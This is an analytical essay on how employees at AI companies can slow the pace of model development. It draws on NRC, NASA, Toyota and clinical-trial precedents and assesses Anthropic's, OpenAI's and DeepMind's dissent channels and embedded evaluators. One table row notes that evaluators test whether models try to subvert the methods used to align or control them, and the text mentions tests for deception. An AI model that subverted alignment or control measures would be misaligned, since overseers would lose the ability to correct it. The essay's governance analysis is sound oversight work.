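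Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC cut its target for answering differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, depending on how much the issue matters for safety. If the agency meets the new target, dissenters will more often get an answer in time to affect events. The agency's head of operations said that reviews would be just as thorough, but the agency had tested the faster approach only twice, both times on objections to drafts.

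*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission collected more than 400 concerns about its two procedures for handling staff dissent. People who had filed objections worried mostly about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who decided the objections worried mostly about how much time the procedures took. Interviewees widely agreed that the agency would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. Staff who want to slow an AI lab down should ask whether a proposed channel has that same purpose.

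A fair hearing doesn't prevent retaliation either. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports a 2016 survey in which every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion described some negative consequence. Yet eight of the nine earlier respondents said they had been treated fairly. Both results may be accurate, because an outside panel can treat an argument fairly while the dissenter's boss resents it and still writes the dissenter's performance review.

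### Arrangements that halt work

US regulators made stop-work authority compulsory on offshore oil and gas rigs in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people. Anyone on a rig who sees imminent danger can order work to stop without first convincing their boss, and the people doing the work must comply immediately. Work resumes only when the person with final authority decides that the danger is over and records that decision in writing.

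Workers' authority to stop unsafe work helps only if someone recognizes the danger and dares to act. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had this authority, but they explained away a worrying pressure test result and carried on. It is also hard to measure how many accidents stop-work authority prevents, because nobody knows which of the stopped jobs would have gone wrong.

Toyota made stopping the production line routine. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which summons the team leader. If they can fix the problem before the car leaves that part of the line, the line keeps moving; otherwise it stops. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, so a worker can ask for help often without becoming known as a troublemaker.

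The best evidence for Toyota's approach comes from a factory in Fremont, California. General Motors had closed it in 1982, when it was one of the company's worst plants. Toyota reopened it with GM in 1984, rehired many of the same workers and gave them the cord. Within about two years, its quality was among the best of any GM plant. Toyota also changed the training, the management and the way teams worked, so the cord explains only part of the improvement.

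Objections can also pause office work. The NRC's non-concurrence process, which began in 2006, lets an employee contest a draft before a manager signs it. From 2010 to 2018, staff used it almost 15 times a year, about five times as often as they filed differing professional opinions. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three-quarters of those who had objected said they got worse performance reviews afterward, and 63 percent felt excluded from work activities. The NRC's inspector general confirmed several of the complaints about reviews. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding, so a pause doesn't guarantee that managers will reconsider.

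NASA's process addresses a failure that has killed two shuttle crews. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold could stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. The company at first advised against launching. After NASA managers challenged that advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The seals failed, and all seven astronauts died. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision hadn't known about Thiokol's original advice.

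Seven more astronauts died in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. Engineers had asked for images of a wing that foam had struck during launch, but managers didn't pursue them. NASA then created its current dissent process. The two sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on and the case for each position. A manager decides, and the dissenter can appeal up to the head of the agency. Managers usually put the contested decision on hold, according to POGO, but they may go ahead if they accept responsibility for the risk.

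The process might not have saved Challenger. The engineers who objected worked for a contractor, and only NASA's direct employees can use it. Contractors can use a separate anonymous system, which NASA set up in 1987, but it is designed for investigating hazards rather than settling an argument the night before a launch. The managers might also have accepted responsibility for the risk and launched. That exception makes sense when NASA can reverse a decision after an appeal, which it can't do with a launch.

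There is too little evidence to say how often NASA's dissent process changes a decision. Its records are scattered among offices, with no central list. At least two disputes have reached the head of the agency. One safety manager helped with two disputes, which took four to seven months.

### Rules that come before the results

Another advantage of clinical trials is that the people running them can agree on when to stop before they know the results. An independent board looks at the results during the trial. The doctors and patients usually don't know who is getting the drug, but the board can compare the groups. If one group is doing much worse, the board can advise the sponsor to stop.

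The limits must be strict because a board that keeps checking will eventually see an alarming difference by chance. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5 percent level gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. With five evenly spaced checks at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 percent. Many trials therefore stop early only for a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. Boards may also use their judgment, particularly when patients are being harmed.

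In 1989, a US trial stopped testing two drugs for irregular heartbeats on the advice of the board monitoring it. The researchers reported that 56 of 730 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely because the drugs suppressed irregular beats, and many assumed this would save lives. The board changed the outcome because it could see the deaths in both groups and had no stake in the drugs.

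Agreeing on limits in advance also makes them harder to change. Before a trial starts, its sponsor doesn't know whether the rule will make it give up a valuable drug. Once the results are in, it has a reason to argue for a looser rule.

### What fails to carry over to AI

David Robinson's comparison of AI with nuclear power and aviation has limits, because all these arrangements work best when people can agree on what they see. If a car door doesn't fit, the worker and her team leader can both see the gap. In a clinical trial, the board can count deaths. But people who disagree about whether to train the next AI model can seldom settle the dispute with test results.

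In the earlier illustration, delaying a training run by six weeks costs $600 million. If the delay might prevent a $60 billion disaster, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 1 percentage point. A researcher who expects a reduction of 3 points would stop, and a manager who expects 0.1 would continue. Stopping work gives them time to argue but may not bring them closer to agreement. A hold is more useful for a narrower question that they can settle, such as whether a particular security control works.

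Toyota can let every worker stop the line because most stops are short. Imagine an AI lab with 5,000 employees, each with a 1 percent chance of stopping training in a given year. That would mean about 50 stops a year, and if each took a week to resolve, the lab would train almost nothing. The lab could instead give the power only to 100 safety testers, which would mean about one stop a year, or let any employee stop a run for a day while someone with authority looked at the evidence. Neither arrangement would let an employee impose the year-long pause that some dissenters want.

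Rivals also matter much more in AI. If the NRC shuts down a reactor, that reactor is much less likely to melt down, whatever other plants do. If a board stops a trial, the patients in it stop taking the drug. But if one lab halts a model that could endanger everyone, a competitor may build a similar one a few months later. The halt might still give the first lab time to fix its model or warn others, but it can't remove the danger the way closing a reactor does. Manhattan Project scientists also worried about a rival, Germany, but only Rotblat quit when it dropped out of the race.

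A power to stop work also helps only staff who want to slow down. An engineer who thinks a six-week delay is a waste of time can't use it. A lab with a channel that guarantees a reply would have to answer both her and the colleague who wants a longer delay.

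## Which arrangements at AI companies connect dissent to decisions about pace?

A worried employee at an AI company can usually find someone to tell. Judging by the cases so far, telling them is most likely to slow a model down when five conditions hold:

1. Her concern reaches someone with the authority to delay the model.
2. That person has to answer.
3. She is safe from retaliation.
4. The person deciding doesn't lose money by agreeing with her.
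5. The delay still makes sense if rival companies carry on.

No single condition is essential. Google dropped Project Maven, for example, even though that meant giving up a contract. But a company that improves only one condition may gain little. If each of the five conditions held 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. Perfect protection from retaliation would raise that to 24 percent.

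### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, set out levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI, the company promised to stop if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Sanders later quoted to Dario Amodei the company's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures.

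This promise was useful to dissenters because a tester only had to show that a model had reached a certain level and that the safeguards weren't ready. She didn't have to persuade anyone that AI was moving too fast.

But Anthropic wrote the rule, judged its own compliance, and could change the rule. In 2024 the company admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and the next version of the policy doubled the time allowed between rounds to six months. Anthropic said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025 it excluded more kinds of malicious insider from one of its security standards, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It argued that few employees could steal a model anyway. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company struggling to meet its own rules could have made the same ones.

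On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic justifies the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July version of the framework, by arguing that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

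In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. He writes that many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans."

Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so the problem it described was foreseeable when it made the promise. It also acknowledges that the situation it fears, where it pauses and less careful companies pull ahead, "has not yet arisen." Changing the promise early was more honest than breaking it in a crisis, but staff lost it just as models were becoming dangerous enough for it to matter. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 shows that a company can pause without having promised to, but a promise matters most when the company's leaders don't want to pause.

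Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to be doubling the rate of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risks are contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it promises to wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

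These promises will rarely constrain Anthropic, because its rivals are usually too close for it to have clear evidence that it is alone. The first promise also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it led by 8 weeks and needed 20 weeks to make a model safe, it could resume training with most of the safety work unfinished. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, which leaves the choice to its leaders.

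### What an Anthropic employee can do with an objection

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its responsible scaling policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report. The options include the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The choice matters because the officer also approves decisions about developing and releasing models. A board member can receive complaints about the officer. Anthropic says it will investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, update the board every quarter and protect the person who made the report.

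In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded version of this procedure, which also lets employees ask informally whether something might break the policy. The policy bars exit agreements that stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the agreement exists. OpenAI used these kinds of terms until 2024.

On paper, this channel does well on reach and protection. But it covers only breaches of the policy, and since February, training a stronger model before safeguards are ready has rarely counted as one. A tester who could have reported a broken promise in 2025 might now have only a disagreement, which the channel doesn't cover. When Anthropic weakened that promise, it also made the channel less useful for disputes about pace.

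Staff who disagree can also raise objections through the risk reports that Anthropic publishes on its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft each report, and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision, then send the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a researcher's written criticism can reach people above the chief executive.

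It reaches them after the decision, and the policy doesn't require anyone to reply to her. The reports also mostly cover models that Anthropic has already trained and begun to use, so an objection to starting the next training run would have no obvious place in them.

Fewer people at Anthropic may now be able to make an informed criticism. Until July 2026, the company's policy gave the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now guarantees the full report to only 200 employees, about 4 percent of its 5,300 staff, and the others get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows.

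### The trust and the founders

Of those at Anthropic, the trustees are best placed to agree with a dissenter, because they have no financial interest in the company and elect most of its directors. Since April 2026, they have also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and they must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

They can block a decision directly only when Anthropic justifies it largely by the danger that other companies' models already pose. If the company concludes that its own model's risks are low, it doesn't need their approval, so it matters a great deal whether that conclusion is right. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research and did not think that part adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how people used its model,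 from which readers could learn little about the overall risk.

The founders have most of the remaining power, and public shareholders have almost no control. According to Fortune's description of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, a holding company owned by the seven co-founders gets a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. That control ends if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

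This structure protects founders who want to slow down, because impatient investors can't outvote them. It gives much less help to a researcher who wants to slow down when the founders don't. She would need the trust to elect directors who would overrule or replace the chief executive, which is a drastic step for a six-week delay. As far as is known, the trust has never used its power over the board to slow a model. The filing also allows the trust's powers to be changed.

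The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and can do so without losing their vote. Giving the shares away reduces their financial interest in speed but doesn't remove it. A founder who began with $10 billion in shares and gave away 80 percent would still lose $100 million if a delay cut the price by 5 percent.

### OpenAI's safety bodies

An objection at OpenAI may pass through the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are staff, and then the chief executive before it reaches the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision to release a model.

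OpenAI made that committee independent of management in September 2024, and Sam Altman, who had been a member, left it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the other members were the directors Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The foundation also has a financial interest in the company, since it received a stake of about 26 percent in the restructuring.

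Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had dealt with a risk. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but there is no public evidence that the committee ordered it. OpenAI also has a Mission Advisory Council, which, as far as is known, can advise but can't delay a model.

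This secrecy discourages dissent, because OpenAI's staff can't tell whether an objection that reached Kolter's committee would change anything. The committee could publish a yearly count of the delays it requested and the delays it got, without revealing anything about the models. If the count were zero for several years, staff would at least know to try something else.

### Google DeepMind and its unions

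Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg. The company's Frontier Safety Framework calls for bodies such as these to review the response plan when tests show that a model is approaching a dangerous capability. Both councils are internal, and neither is known to have delayed a model because an employee objected.

DeepMind spent years trying to get a more independent legal structure from Google, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. A DeepMind researcher who disagrees about pace can therefore appeal only as far as Google's executives and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

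No union at a frontier lab is known to have bargained over when the company trains or releases a model. DeepMind has seen more union activity than most labs. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google's decision to drop a pledge not to use AI for weapons and to its reported sales to the Israeli military. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union has organized Google employees since 2021, but it does not negotiate a companywide contract.

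### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator can learn what staff know and tell the public, which most internal channels can't do. OpenAI notes that outside testers have examined its models before release since GPT-4. But a test just before release comes too late for someone who objects to training the model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training and follow the decisions about it.

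| Evaluator and company | Team and length | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Risks, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Led by Faculty, its AI business | Models, their alignment and their safeguards |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them |
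| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception |

OpenAI has also signed agreements with METR and with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require METR to remove sensitive information. The categories of sensitive information are set beforehand, but Anthropic decides what falls into them.

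The first big test came in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This speed-up is especially relevant to disputes about pace because it helps determine whether a model counts as "highly capable." METR was free to share its broadest conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

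Someone who wants AI to slow down should take that reason seriously, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help its rivals do the same. But redaction means outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and when its conclusions depended on that evidence. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

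*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss its examiners.

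Gyges is right that METR can't stop a training run. His doubts about its independence are less consistent with METR's record, since it had publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report four months before he wrote. Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't exist yet. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators.

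Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving evaluators the same access as employees. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included giving the company time to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The program it announced in November gives evaluators narrower access than Altman promised. Many safety researchers said it fell far short (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) praises the choice of assessors but thinks the company is backing away from the promise.

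Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction. If Transluce found a serious problem in the last week of its assessment and waited a month to publish, OpenAI might already have released the model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses one safeguard against this. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers could find out if OpenAI kept it away from something important.

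### Can staff speak to evaluators freely?

Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can speak directly to its employees, and OpenAI's program includes a protocol for discussions with employees. But this access doesn't guarantee that employees can answer evaluators' questions safely. Tomek Korbak blamed his October dismissal from OpenAI on his contact with METR, though OpenAI disputes that explanation. Whoever is right, a colleague might reasonably decide to tell METR as little as possible.

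A lab could reduce this fear with a written rule that any employee may tell an embedded evaluator anything relevant to safety, without asking permission or being disciplined for it. The evaluators have already promised to protect confidential information, so this is much less risky than letting staff talk to anyone. The rule would still need an exception for secrets unrelated to safety, and someone would have to judge borderline cases. No frontier lab is known to have published such a rule. Without one, employees have little protection, because California's AI safety law doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator.

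The evaluators can also help employees raise concerns without being identified. In an office where everyone can see who visits METR's desks, an employee who asks for a meeting stands out. If METR instead interviewed 50 randomly chosen researchers every quarter, nobody could tell which of them had wanted to complain.

### Proposals that would give staff more influence

A lab could set stop conditions in advance and make them difficult to weaken. For example, it could agree not to train a stronger model until its security team had passed a particular test, and to require the trust's consent and a 90-day wait to relax that condition. Staff would then argue about whether the team had passed, which they are more likely to settle than whether AI is moving too fast.

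The main objection is that nobody knows how to write good conditions years ahead. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. It rewrote its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." A badly written condition could stop a harmless model or let through a dangerous one. Conditions for the next six months would be easier to write, and the 90-day wait could apply only to changes that weaken them.

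Another proposal is to poll technical staff anonymously every quarter and show the results to the board. The company could ask them whether it should start its next training run on schedule, and what evidence would change their minds. Directors who mostly hear from executives would learn whether 5 percent or 60 percent of researchers wanted to wait. If a lab had 2,000 technical staff, 200 randomly chosen replies would be enough to estimate that share to within about 7 points.

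A poll can still mislead. People who feel strongly are more likely to reply, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey shows how much the results depend on the questions and the number of people who answer them. If word leaked that most of a listed company's researchers want it to stop, its share price could fall within minutes, so executives would be tempted to write bland questions. In a team of five, people may also guess who said what. The lab could report only companywide results and have an embedded evaluator run the poll, but the fear of leaks would remain.

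Staff could also elect a director. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, though shareholders normally choose the chair, who can break a tie. An elected director could ask for test results, question executives directly and put delaying a model on the board's agenda.

If employees could elect a director, they might choose someone who wants to go faster. Anthropic's staff held about $44 million in shares each on average when it listed, so a delay that lowered the price by 1 percent would cost the average employee about $440,000. OpenAI's staff made their greatest show of strength in 2023, when they had a large share sale at stake, and used it to bring back their chief executive. Staff elections favor the majority, so a frightened minority could end up with a director who opposes them. Limiting the vote to safety staff would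 help that minority, but it would be hard to justify to everyone else.

A board with equal numbers of staff and management directors can also deadlock. If it splits evenly over a training run, the run normally continues, because executives have already started it and the board hasn't voted to stop it. The board could instead require a majority vote before training begins on the company's most dangerous models, but either side could then withhold its votes to bargain over something unrelated.

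Requiring written answers to formal dissent would take much less effort. Any researcher could file an objection to a training run, and a named executive would have to reply before the run began, with a copy to the board. If 40 people raised the same objection, one reply would be enough. The chief executive could still reject the objection, but would have to give reasons that the directors could compare with later events.

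At other organizations, such replies have often just restated the policy. Lawyers may also dislike the idea, because a company that writes down why it dismissed a warning creates evidence for anyone who sues after a disaster. Managers might then discourage staff from filing objections, or write uninformative answers. A thorough objection to an AI model would also contain details that rivals want, so the company would have to restrict who could read it. These drawbacks are real but small compared with those of a staff-elected board. The deadline matters most, because a reply that arrives after training has finished can't delay it.

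Collective bargaining is the hardest arrangement to use to influence pace, because American law generally doesn't require employers to negotiate over which products they make or when. The law also excludes supervisors, which could rule out some of the senior researchers a lab most fears losing. A union would represent people who want bigger bonuses as well as people who want a pause, and it might drop the demand for a pause in exchange for bigger bonuses.

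A union could still help dissenters indirectly by winning a rule that the company must show good cause before it fires anyone. If OpenAI had had a union contract with this rule, an independent arbitrator could have examined the evidence against the three researchers it dismissed in October. Staff would have found it safer to talk about pace, even though the union itself would never have mentioned it.

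### Competition and the antitrust suit

Even a chief executive who agrees with the dissenters has to consider what rivals will do, and US antitrust law makes it risky to ask them. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

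The suit doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The subscribers need evidence of an agreement, and similar statements or simultaneous slowdowns by several executives aren't enough. But even a weak suit can make a company's lawyers cautious. If two friends at different labs discuss how long their employers should pause, their messages could be used in court. Staff face less legal risk when they petition the government together, because antitrust law generally permits this even for competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore had a better reason to address Washington than many of its critics acknowledged.

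An antitrust exemption may not come soon. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could at least clarify which conversations between companies are safe, such as sharing a method for detecting deception in models, and which are not, such as agreeing on release dates.

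A company can lawfully slow down by itself, but whether that is worthwhile depends on the reason. A lab that waits six weeks to stop spies from stealing its next model gets most of the benefit even if every rival keeps training. Waiting a year to give the world time to prepare achieves little unless the others wait too. A dissenter who wants her company to act alone should therefore ask for time to fix a specific problem, such as weak security.

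A careful company that loses the lead may also lose less influence than its leaders fear. Amodei concedes in a footnote to his November essay that setting a good example still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. He writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop." He doesn't say what evidence would persuade him that it couldn't, who else could make that judgment, or whether an employee who reached that conclusion first could make him respond.

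He wants Congress to require embedded evaluators and to limit how fast AI may improve itself. Such a law would bind every American lab, so a company that slowed down to comply would lose less ground to its rivals and wouldn't need an agreement with them. The law wouldn't cover Chinese labs.

### How the arrangements compare

The last column assumes that no law or agreement restrains competitors.

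| Arrangement | Reaches someone who can delay a model? | Must they answer? | Is the dissenter protected? | Can they agree without losing money? | Could a delay hold while rivals continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's breach reports | Yes, if the policy was broken | They must investigate | Promised | No | A short one |
| Anthropic's trust | Yes, but mostly through the board | No | No specific promise | Yes | A short one; investors can't easily overrule it |
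| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | No known duty | Depends on the company | Partly | A short one |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Possibly | No known duty | Depends on the company | No | A short one |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Indirectly, through publication | No | Unclear | Evaluators at METR can, but they don't decide | No power to delay |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Indirectly, within an agreed scope | No | Unclear, and in dispute | Varies, and they don't decide | No power to delay |
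| Stop conditions (proposed) | Yes | Yes, if they are clear | Better, since breaking them may be illegal | No, but they agreed before knowing the cost | Until the company changes them |
| Staff poll (proposed) | Yes | Only if the board agrees to | Yes, unless it leaks | Depends on the board | A short one |
| Staff-elected director (proposed) | Yes | In the boardroom | Partly | No, if staff own shares | A short one, if staff want it |
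| Written answers (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Only with a separate rule | No | A short one |
| Union contract (proposed) | Seldom on pace | On pay and conditions | Yes, with a good-cause rule | No | Unlikely to cover it |
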